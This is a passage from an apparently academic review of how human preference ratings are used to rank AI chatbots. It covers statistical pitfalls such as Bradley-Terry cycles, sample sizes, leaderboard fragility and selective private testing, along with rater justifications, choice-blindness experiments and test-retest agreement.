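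The formula doesn't adjust for the individual rater, so its margins of error are too narrow if many people came back for more sessions. Petrova and colleagues correctly say that their model handles people who belong to several groups, but this doesn't account for one person giving several verdicts. Researchers can allow for that by repeatedly resampling the raters, keeping each person's verdicts together, and checking how much the ranking changes.

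HUMAINE's best-known result is a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the top model. The analysis generated many sets of model scores that were plausible given the data, and Gemini came first in 95.6% of them. If many people returned, the sets should have varied more, and the probability could be lower.

### Testing whether one scale is enough

A ranking places every model on a single scale, and researchers can test whether that scale fits the pairwise results. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses the fact that, under Bradley-Terry, how often A beats B and B beats C determines how often A beats C. If the first two rates are both 60%, the third must be 69%. If A beat C only 55% of the time in a large sample, no set of scores could fit all three results.

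The order A, B, C would still be right in that case. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of consistency. The weak form only requires A to beat C at least half the time, which 55% satisfies. The strong form, which Bradley-Terry guarantees, requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C, so here at least 60%. When only the weak form holds, the ranking identifies the winner of each pair, but the scores give the wrong margins.

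When the weak form fails, no ranking is right. This can happen even if every rater is perfectly consistent:

| Raters | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 commuters | A | B | C |
| 100 students | B | C | A |
| 100 parents | C | A | B |

If 300 raters are split equally into commuters, parents and students, majority votes may not produce a consistent ranking of three models. Commuters and parents prefer A to B, so A wins 200 to 100. Commuters and students prefer B to C, and students and parents prefer C to A, by the same margin. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. The groups can differ in size, as long as each contains less than half the raters.

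Bradley-Terry would give A, B and C equal scores and predict an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one. Leaving out a pair makes the error worse. If researchers never compared A with C, the formula would multiply A's 2-to-1 odds over B by B's 2-to-1 odds over C and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when A would win only 33%.

The pairwise results alone also can't show that these groups exist. The same two-to-one splits would appear if there were no groups and each rater chose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that researchers need rankings of at least three responses to identify hidden types of rater. If each person in the example ranked all three models, only three of the six possible orders would appear, and the groups would be obvious.

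### Circles in real data

Chance can also produce circles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If three models are equally good and researchers compare each pair once, they will get a circle a quarter of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that when models are evenly spaced on a Bradley-Terry scale, nearly all circles involve models that are close together on the scale, and the number of circles grows only in proportion to the number of models.

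*Game Arena* (2026) illustrates this with AI models that played Werewolf, a game of bluffing. Random samples of 1,000 games averaged about two circles each. Samples as large as the full dataset averaged 0.05, and the dataset itself contained none. A circle in a small study is therefore weak evidence that preferences really conflict.

Circles can persist in larger datasets. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models on measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, giving each measure one vote. It found at least one circle in 51 of 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The researchers searched many combinations of models and measures, so finding one circle per subject was not difficult. But the result shows how models with different strengths can produce circles. Raters who care about different qualities could produce them in the same way.

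*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise could explain inconsistent choices by language models. In a set of moral dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. For every combination of model and dataset tested, the inconsistencies were larger than noise would produce. People may be more or less consistent than these models.

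The closest evidence about people comes from Chatbot Arena. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked for sets of three models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of these sets and contradicted the majority on at least one pair in the other 23%. Some of these contradictions could be real cycles, in which most voters also preferred the third model to the first, but others could come from pairs with too few votes to be sure of the majority.

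How often circles should appear depends on how much raters agree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates the chance of a circle when raters rank models at random. With three such raters, any three models have a one in 18 chance of forming a circle, and a set of 28 models has at least a 40% chance of containing one. Real raters agree that some models are much better than others, so circles are most likely among models of similar quality. HUMAINE averages only about 63 comparisons per pair, which makes circles hard to detect. Its ranking could therefore be reliable at the top and bottom but contain undetected circles in the middle.

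### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Suppose model A's true win rate against model B is 55%. Researchers need about 780 comparisons to tell this apart from an even split if they accept the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and want the usual 80% chance of detecting one that does. With that many comparisons, chance alone would rarely push the win rate of an equal model above 53.5%, and a model with a true rate of 55% would pass that mark about 80% of the time.

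The number of comparisons needed to detect which model is better roughly quadruples when the better model's lead over 50% halves. A 60% win rate takes about 190 comparisons to detect, 52% takes about 4,900 and 51% takes about 19,600. These figures count only comparisons with a winner. At HUMAINE's 65% tie rate on trust, detecting a 55% win rate would take more than 2,200 comparisons, including ties.

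HUMAINE has far fewer than 780 comparisons for most pairs of AI models, but each model took part in about 1,700 in total. Bradley-Terry also uses two models' results against shared opponents to estimate the gap between them. This indirect evidence makes the ranking more precise than direct comparisons alone would, if a single scale fits the results.

The calculation also assumes that every judgement is independent. If each rater gives five, a rater who likes short answers may favour the same model all five times. The within-rater correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if one person's judgements are no more alike than judgements from different people, and 1 if they are always the same. The number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgements per rater and *r* is the correlation. With five judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the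 factor is 1.4, so the study needs about 1,100 comparisons, from 220 raters, instead of 780.

Collecting more judgements from the same people soon adds little information. If judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand from one rater provide less information than one each from ten raters. Recruiting more people costs more, because each one needs time to read the instructions, but it is the only way to learn whether other people share the first raters' tastes.

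### Counting raters or counting choices

*CounselPlex* (Kim, Godiva and Ro, 2026) compared a spoken counselling system with an earlier version. Five raters on Prolific each judged the same 20 pairs of responses. They preferred the new system 52 times and the old one 33 times, with 15 ties.

All five raters chose the new system more often, by margins ranging from 13–5 to 11–9. Kim and colleagues then counted each rater once and calculated the probability that all five would lean the same way if each were equally likely to lean either way, which is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. This is the lowest value possible with five raters, so the result could not have fallen below the usual 0.05 threshold, however strongly the raters preferred the new system. A sixth rater who agreed would have lowered it to 0.031.

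Treating the 85 decided choices as independent would have given a value of about 0.05, but they came from only five people. At a within-rater correlation of 0.1, the 100 judgements would carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Kim and colleagues reasonably call the study exploratory and its result inconclusive.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT*, tested a companion system in which several AI characters talk to the user. Twenty raters each judged ten pairs of conversations, one from MASCOT and one from a simpler system, with two raters for each of the 100 pairs. They chose MASCOT in 151 of the 200 comparisons. The researchers treated these choices as independent, which gave a *p*-value of 2.74 × 10^−13.

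That figure overstates the certainty, but the conclusion holds even if each rater's ten choices amounted to a single choice. The study would then have 20 independent results, about 15 of them for MASCOT, and a *p*-value of about 0.04. The shared conversations seem to cause no problem, because both raters preferred MASCOT in 57 of the 100 pairs, the number expected from independent choices at a rate of 75.5%.

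### How easily the order changes

A study with too few raters can give a different ranking each time it is repeated. Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random from PRISM, ranked the models, and repeated this 1,000 times. The top ten models' scores overlapped so much that samples of this size could hardly separate them. A hundred people would have held about 535 conversations, so each of the 21 models would have appeared in only about 100 opening turns.

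The ranking also changed with the topic of conversation and the participants' region. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. The models date from 2023 and some of the regional groups were small, so the individual shifts matter less now than the warning about sample size.

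Rankings based on large datasets can also be fragile. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the two versions of GPT-4 in first and second place.

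In the two votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Under Bradley-Terry, a model's score falls nearly twice as much when it loses to a model it should beat 90% of the time as when it loses to an equal.

The researchers ran the same test on other platforms, including some with AI judges, and on basketball results:

| Data | Judge | Results removed to change first place | Total | Share |
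|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The 0.003% figure is alarming only if first place matters. Huang and colleagues chose the two votes because removing them changes the order, and removing two at random would almost never do so. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Basketball rankings are nearly as fragile, and few people would take that as evidence of bad refereeing.

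Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more stable because experts judged responses to carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also had only six models, which may have differed more in quality, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Leaderboards could avoid much of the problem by ranking models as tied when their order could easily be reversed.

Bad votes can be common, and they can change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They also cite Min and colleagues, who showed that a few hundred deliberately planted votes, among 1.7 million, could change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

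### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can also distort a ranking by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model under hidden names and then made only one public. Meta tested 27 versions on the main site before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

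Publishing only the best score favours lucky models as well as good ones. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere, where most of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If 400 points mean odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings, the higher-scoring copy would be expected to win 52.4% of the time.

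Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing the better version is ordinary product development, so only the part of the gap due to luck misleads readers. The paper's simulations don't show how large that part is, because the simulated versions also differ in quality. Its estimates of the total gain also conflict, with one passage giving about 100 points for ten versions and another about 50 points for 20.

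If the site scored the chosen version only on votes cast after its release, a score inflated by luck would tend to fall. Singh and colleagues instead recommend publishing every version's score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. The site's operators replied in 2025 that they invited all developers to submit more models, so heavier testing by one developer was not unfair to the rest.

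Private testing also gives developers more of the site's data. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by raising its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer with this data can therefore climb the ranking without improving its model much for other uses.

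In December 2024, the operators published a policy that promised consistent sampling, which Singh and colleagues believe was partly a response to their questions. Yet in early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for those from Reka, a smaller company. The site had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can weaken the ranking because Bradley-Terry needs a chain of shared opponents to place old and new models on the same scale.

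Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so the researchers had a commercial interest in the findings, which they disclose. But the problem with selecting the best score follows from the arithmetic, so it holds whether or not readers trust the researchers. It also affects recruited studies in which researchers try several versions of a system and report only the winner, unless they retest that version with new raters.

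## What written justifications show

A ranking can show that raters prefer model B to model A, but a developer who wants to improve A also needs to know why. Ruth's explanation, "B asked about my hours, A just gave me a list", suggests that A should ask more questions or write fewer lists. Before changing A, the developer would want to know how many other raters gave similar reasons and whether those reasons determined their choices.

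### Ways of asking for a reason

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to comment at the end of each conversation on what was good, bad or missing and what an ideal interaction would look like. An open question can turn up complaints the researchers hadn't thought of. For example, one participant complained that the model hadn't asked any questions, saying that a conversation should go back and forth. But the question isn't about why one response beat another, and participants answer it after spending every turn except the first with a single model.

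Zhang and colleagues asked raters for a reason immediately after a choice, so each explanation in Community Alignment is about why they chose one response over three others. One rater praised a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. The dataset contains roughly 100,000 explanations, or about 28 per rater. Raters had to write them in English even after comparing responses in another language, so some may have given the reason that was easiest to express in English.

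Rating a list of possible reasons is quicker than writing a justification, and the ratings don't need interpreting, but a list can suggest reasons that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. After each PRISM conversation, participants used sliders to rate how important each of seven qualities had been to their choice in the opening turn. They typically rated safety at about 79 out of 100 and marked it as not applicable in only 8% of conversations. Yet "safe" wasn't among the 20 most common adjectives in their written comments on the same conversations. Some participants may have expressed the same concern in other words, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many wouldn't have mentioned safety without the slider.

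Kirk and colleagues also surveyed people before any conversation about how important each quality was in general, and later asked how well the chosen model had performed on it. Apart from safety, the performance ratings correlated strongly with people's reasons for choosing (0.62 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match), while the earlier survey answers correlated only weakly with them (0.15 to 0.30). Someone who had said factual accuracy was vital was only slightly more likely to give it as a reason for a choice.

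One explanation is that general values don't matter much in a particular conversation. For example, participants can't use accuracy to choose between two equally accurate recipes. Another explanation is that participants who enjoyed a conversation moved most of the sliders to the right. Ratings of accuracy and helpfulness as reasons correlated at 0.66, so the list did not separate them well.

### Sorting free text into categories

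To count the reasons in thousands of comments, researchers sort the reasons into categories, a process called coding. They usually read a sample, write a codebook that defines each category, and have at least two people apply it independently. The coders then compare their answers, discuss the differences and rewrite any unclear definitions.

Ruth's sentence shows why category definitions matter. "B asked about my hours" clearly belongs in a category such as "adapts to the user", but "A just gave me a list" is harder to classify. One coder might file it under "format" because Ruth mentions a list. Another might think Ruth would have liked a list that took account of her shifts, and file the whole sentence under "adapts to the user". A developer who read the first coder's results might remove the lists, which wouldn't help if the second coder was right.

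Counting how often coders agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 justifications for complaints about format:

| | Coder 2 finds a complaint | Coder 2 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 finds a complaint | 10 | 5 |
| Coder 1 finds none | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 justifications. Each finds a complaint in 15% of them, so coding at random at that rate would produce agreement on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it is (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5) = 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each coder had found a complaint in half of the justifications, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

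Coders who share a misunderstanding can reach a high kappa and still be wrong. This is a particular risk when researchers use several copies of one AI model as coders, so they should check a sample by hand.

Many justifications are vague, so even coding them accurately may not reveal much. The most common adjectives in PRISM's 8,011 comments were "helpful" and "informative", and a developer can't learn from either word what to change.

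### Criteria that raters weigh themselves

CoVal avoids some of these problems by asking people what a good response should do. After raters had ranked the four responses to a prompt, Hitzig and colleagues asked them to rate six possible criteria from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether a response should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size shows how much the rater cares. Raters could also add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these.

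If the prompt had been Ruth's question about sleep, a rater might have given "asks about working hours" an 8, "recommends pills" a −9 and "uses a numbered list" a 0. Researchers can apply these ratings to responses the rater has never seen, which they can't easily do with Ruth's sentence.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as an instruction to be neutral and also take a side. That left 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. Some of these criteria still conflict. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full list includes criteria for both giving the arguments on each side and taking a clear, one-sided stance.

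The researchers therefore released two versions of the data. CoVal-full keeps every usable criterion. To make CoVal-core, they used a language model to reword and merge similar criteria, with some human review, and kept up to four that were highly rated and compatible with each other. In the basic income example, CoVal-core keeps the request for pros and cons but drops the request for a clear stance. The core version is easier to use but leaves out the preferences of people who wanted something different.

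A response's core score is the share of criteria it meets. For the full score, each criterion the response meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one that a single rater wrote and rated 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10. One person's strong opinion can therefore count almost as much as the milder opinion of 16 people, which preserves unusual views but makes the score sensitive to one rater's whims.

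### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, to judge new responses to 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three responses per prompt: the one the original raters had liked most and two rewrites of it by a language model. The model made each rewrite in up to three steps, adding a criterion at each step for one and making general improvements for the other.

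Excluding ties, individual raters chose the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The researchers averaged all the raters' rankings into a single order for each prompt. The full scores matched this order on 75% of pairs and the core scores on 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The figure for individuals is lower because people disagree. If 70% of raters prefer the same response in each pair, criteria that identify the majority's choice in 75% of pairs would match an individual's choice 60% of the time (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). Criteria that always identify the majority's choice would match an individual's choice only 70% of the time.

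New raters' choices were about as predictable as those of returning raters, who had helped to produce the criteria. This suggests that the criteria may work with other people, and that they describe widely shared tastes better than they describe any one rater's reasons.

However, the new responses may have made the test easier. If people preferred both rewrites to the original, and both rewrites scored higher, the scores would match people's preferences in two of the three pairs without explaining why anyone preferred one rewrite to the other. The published figures combine all three pairs, so they don't show how well the scores predicted preferences between the two rewrites.

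The scores did worse on the four original responses, matching the crowd's order on 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core. This is surprising because raters had written their criteria after seeing those responses, and because the responses' scores were further apart, which generally made choices easier to predict in the follow-up study. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of responses are too different for a simple comparison, but the gap suggests that the 75% depends partly on how the new responses were made.

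The criteria could also predict raters' choices without causing them. Raters who endorse "cites studies" might choose responses that cite studies only because those responses are longer and look more thorough. Hitzig and colleagues don't compare their scores with a simple rule such as choosing the longer response. Raters also ranked the responses before they saw the criteria, so some may have ranked by instinct and then approved whichever criteria favoured the response they had ranked first.

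A closer test of individual reasons would check whether Ruth's own ratings of the criteria predict Ruth's choices better than another rater's ratings do. If they don't, the criteria may still be a good summary of what the group likes, but they wouldn't show why Ruth chose B.

### Whether people know why they chose

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can report the causes of their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, in which they asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

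The stocking experiment doesn't show that people are always wrong about themselves, because nobody in it could have given a good reason based on the stockings. Ruth's two responses did differ, and B asked about her hours. But she saw only one version of each, so her explanation that the question made the difference is a plausible guess. To test it, researchers would have to remove the question from B and see whether people like Ruth still chose B.

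In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

### Swapping raters' choices

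Wu ran a version of this experiment with AI responses. Fifty raters on Prolific each chose the better response in 20 pairs, drawn from the conversations Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. After some choices, Wu showed raters a single response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. For four of each rater's 20 pairs, the response shown was the one the rater had rejected.

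Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

That explanation would probably pass an audit like Community Alignment's, because it refers to the text and gives a clear reason. Undetected explanations were similar to genuine ones in length and writing time. A good justification is therefore weak evidence that the rater chose the response for that reason, or even chose it at all.

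The 9% figure alone makes raters look more confused than they were, though. Wu also had AI models code what each explanation referred to, with manual checks:

| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response that the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response that Wu had swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, only general comments such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

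Only 42 explanations clearly defended the rejected response, while 69 described the response the rater had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Excluding vague comments and reported swaps, 62% of the explanations matched the original choice. Many raters evidently remembered something about what they had liked.

These categories are less certain than the detection rate. The AI coders agreed perfectly on whether an explanation reported a swap, which is easy to judge. Deciding which response an explanation refers to is harder when both responses cover the same topic. A second round of AI coding moved 13 explanations out of the category for swapped-in responses, and Wu acknowledges that independent human checks would help.

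The 200 swaps came from only 50 people, but the small sample is not the main problem. Even if each person's four swaps always had the same result, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, and the finding that most swaps went unreported would still hold.

The choice of responses is a more serious concern. The responses were short, came from models that are now several years old, and could share much of their wording. Wu's raters agreed with the original raters' choices only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Many pairs may have had no clear winner, and people would probably notice more swaps if one response were clearly better. Wu could test this by asking raters how sure they were of each choice and comparing how often they noticed swaps when they were sure and when they weren't.

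The page also made the swap hard to spot. It showed only one response, without its original label, so raters couldn't compare the two or check which one they had picked. Many rating tools keep both responses on screen, which should make a swap much easier to notice and help raters write accurate explanations.

Some raters may have noticed a swap without reporting it. The page had told them what they selected, and a paid worker might blame a slip of the mouse or decide that complaining wasn't worth the trouble. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine raters who had reported no swaps described what had happened. Together with the 11 who had reported at least one, they make up 40% of the raters. Some of the nine may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them, but if raters did notice swaps without reporting them, that would also explain why so many described their original choice.

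The swap experiment is better evidence against trusting raters' explanations than against trusting their choices. Wu argues that noticing a swap without objecting makes no difference to AI training, because developers record only the choice, which is wrong whether or not the rater noticed. But ordinary studies don't swap anything, and they record the choice when the rater clicks, so failing to notice a later swap wouldn't change it.

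### Forgetting a choice or never having a preference

Wu concludes that the way researchers ask raters for their preferences partly creates those preferences. Raters' failure to notice a swap doesn't establish this, because it could also be a failure of memory.

Suppose Ruth prefers B because it asked about her hours. A minute later, a page shows her A's response as the one she chose. After reading dozens of similar texts, she might believe this and write that the response had useful tips. Her preference was real, but she has forgotten which response she preferred. Another rater might have seen no difference between the responses and clicked on one at random. This rater would accept the swap just as easily, so accepting it doesn't show whether a rater had a real preference.

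Researchers could test whether Ruth's preferences are stable by showing her the same pair again later, without reminding her of her earlier choice. If she chooses B again, and also repeats her earlier choices on other pairs, she has stable preferences but a poor memory of what she chose. If her choices change at random, she probably had no real preference. The researchers would have to use pairs they hadn't swapped, because a swap could create the preference that the second test is supposed to measure. Wu cites a study in which swapping faces affected people's later choices.

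The 69 explanations that matched the original choice suggest that many raters had a preference, since someone who clicked at random would have had little reason to describe the response they originally chose rather than the one on the screen. The 71 vague comments could have come from raters who had a preference or from raters who clicked at random.

If memory is the problem, researchers can reduce it by asking for the reason on the same page as the choice. Wu's tests of 15 AI judges give some support to the idea that a written reason helps preserve a choice. Wu told each judge that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and nine almost never accepted this. But when the judges' earlier answers contained a choice without a reason, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. For one, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still almost never accepted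 it. Human raters may not benefit in the same way because, unlike AI judges, they can't reread the conversation unless the page lets them.

### Whether explaining a choice improves it

Asking people for explanations might make them choose more carefully, even if the explanations are unreliable. The clearest evidence comes from a different task, judging whether web pages are relevant to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid MTurk workers to rate pages for searches such as one for dogs to adopt. Some workers only gave a rating, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it.

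Workers who copied an excerpt agreed with expert judgements 80% of the time, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They also agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.79 versus 0.61). The researchers got these gains without reading the excerpts. Workers probably read the page more carefully because they needed something to copy, and they may have expected someone to check the excerpt.

Combining several workers' answers reduced the advantage of asking for excerpts. With five judgements per page, accuracy was 92% with excerpts and 86% without. Three judgements with excerpts were still more accurate than five without, so asking for an excerpt could save money if it took little extra time. Doing so added about two seconds, from 27 to 29, for workers who had done at least 20 tasks. Beginners needed longer, and most workers never reached 20 tasks.

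The requirement may also have put off workers who wanted to click quickly, since both versions paid five cents. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) checked whether a different mix of workers could explain the gain, using the 43% of the data they still had. The two versions had similar shares of experienced workers, and accuracy rose by about 13 points among beginners and 15 among experienced workers. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the excerpt version could still have attracted more careful people.

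The content of the excerpts was less dependable. McDonnell and colleagues raised accuracy from 92% to 96% by discarding judgements whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts. But the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 25,000 more judgements.

Free-text reasons, which most preference studies collect, have a weaker record than copied excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues (2020) describe two studies of written reasons. Chang and colleagues found that asking for them did not by itself make image labels more accurate. In the study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers wrote a reason, then reconsidered their answer after reading an argument for the other side. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers improved it further.

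Preference studies could ask for excerpts instead. Ruth could then copy the question she liked, but she would have no text to copy for A's failure to ask one. Workers judging web pages had the same difficulty, because one passage can show that a page is relevant but not that the whole page is irrelevant. Some wrote "N/A". Requiring excerpts might therefore lead raters to give more weight to what a response contains than to what it leaves out.

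It is also harder to tell whether explanations improve a preference, because there is no expert answer to compare it with. Suppose a rater likes response B's tone but can't say why. If she has to write a reason, she might choose response A instead, because "it gave me nine tips" is easy to write. If other raters did the same, they would agree more often, but their choices would reflect what they like less accurately.

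Community Alignment could provide a first test, since raters explained only some of their choices and many people judged the same preset prompts. If the choices that required an explanation were selected at random, researchers could compare how often raters agreed with each other with and without one. They would then need to test whether raters who had to explain a choice were also more likely to make the same choice again.

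## Whether a rater chooses the same way twice

If Ruth judged the two conversations about sleep again next week and chose A instead of B, she might have changed her mind, misread something, or never had much of a preference.

### How a repeat test works

To measure test-retest agreement, researchers must show raters exactly the same responses again, so a multi-turn study has to use saved transcripts. If a rater held the conversations again, the models would write new responses, and researchers couldn't tell whether a different choice came from the rater's inconsistency or from the new responses.

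Researchers should hide the earlier choice and wait long enough for raters to forget it. Otherwise, raters can repeat a verdict from memory without rereading the responses. The wait shouldn't be too long either, because people's tastes and circumstances change. A gap of days or weeks is a reasonable compromise.

Researchers should also swap the positions of the two responses when they repeat a comparison. A rater who always clicks on the left will repeat every choice if the order stays the same and none if it changes. One who clicks at random will repeat about half, so the baseline for a forced choice between two responses is 50%. A high repeat rate doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a rater who asks the same chatbot to choose both times could score 100%.

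### A repeat test with AI responses

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on remembered facts about them. Prolific participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared answers written with and without those memories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

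| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, so they may not be independent. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%. A within-rater correlation of 0.1 would widen it to about 54% to 82%.

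The difference between strong and slight preferences is even less certain. It is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so chance could explain it. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model. Slight preferences are probably less repeatable, but excluding them left only 291 of the 673 pairs in which raters had preferred one response.

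Several features of the study should have made repeating a choice easier. Raters were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference. The ten who came back may also have been more conscientious than the rest. When describing the test, the researchers don't mention swapping the responses' positions, so a habit of favouring one side could also have made choices more consistent. But a rater who switched from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so some of the 24 mismatches may be shifts to or from a tie rather than reversals.

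### Two explanations for 68%

A repeat rate of 68% can mean that only 20% of the original choices were mistakes, rather than 32%. Suppose Ruth favours B but chooses it only 80% of the time, perhaps because she notices different things on each occasion. She chooses B twice with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and A twice with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so her choices match 68% of the time. The repeat rate is lower than 80% because either choice can differ from her usual preference. By the same arithmetic, the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences implies that raters chose their favourite about 85% of the time, and the 58.6% for slight ones implies about 71%.

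The same 68% could also come from a rater who judges some pairs carefully and guesses on the others, the kind of rater that *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models. If careful choices always repeat and guesses repeat half the time, a rater who is careful on 36% of pairs and guesses on 64% will make the same choice twice on 68% of pairs (36% + half of 64%).

Showing each pair two or three times can't distinguish these two raters. With three showings, both would make the same choice every time on 52% of pairs. A fourth showing would begin to separate them, because the first rater would split two against two on 15% of pairs and the second on 24%.

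The difference matters to a developer who trains only on choices that raters repeated. With the first kind of rater, 94% of those choices would be for the response the rater really favours (0.64 ÷ 0.68). With the second, 47% would be pairs of guesses that happened to match (0.32 ÷ 0.68).

Liu and colleagues recommend repeat tests for monitoring raters, because honest people can disagree with an expert about which response is better. In three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to identify careless work, even under ideal conditions. Repeat tests should require fewer choices, provided that careful raters nearly always choose the same response both times.

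If 68% is typical, that condition doesn't hold. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14, a study would fail 94% of random clickers but also about half of the raters whose true rate is 68%. That many repeats can help describe a group but are too few to justify removing an individual rater.

### Repeating other kinds of judgement

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier answers. Eight raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each rater scored three pairs again with the sides reversed, which gave 24 repeated scores per question. Of these, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than one point.

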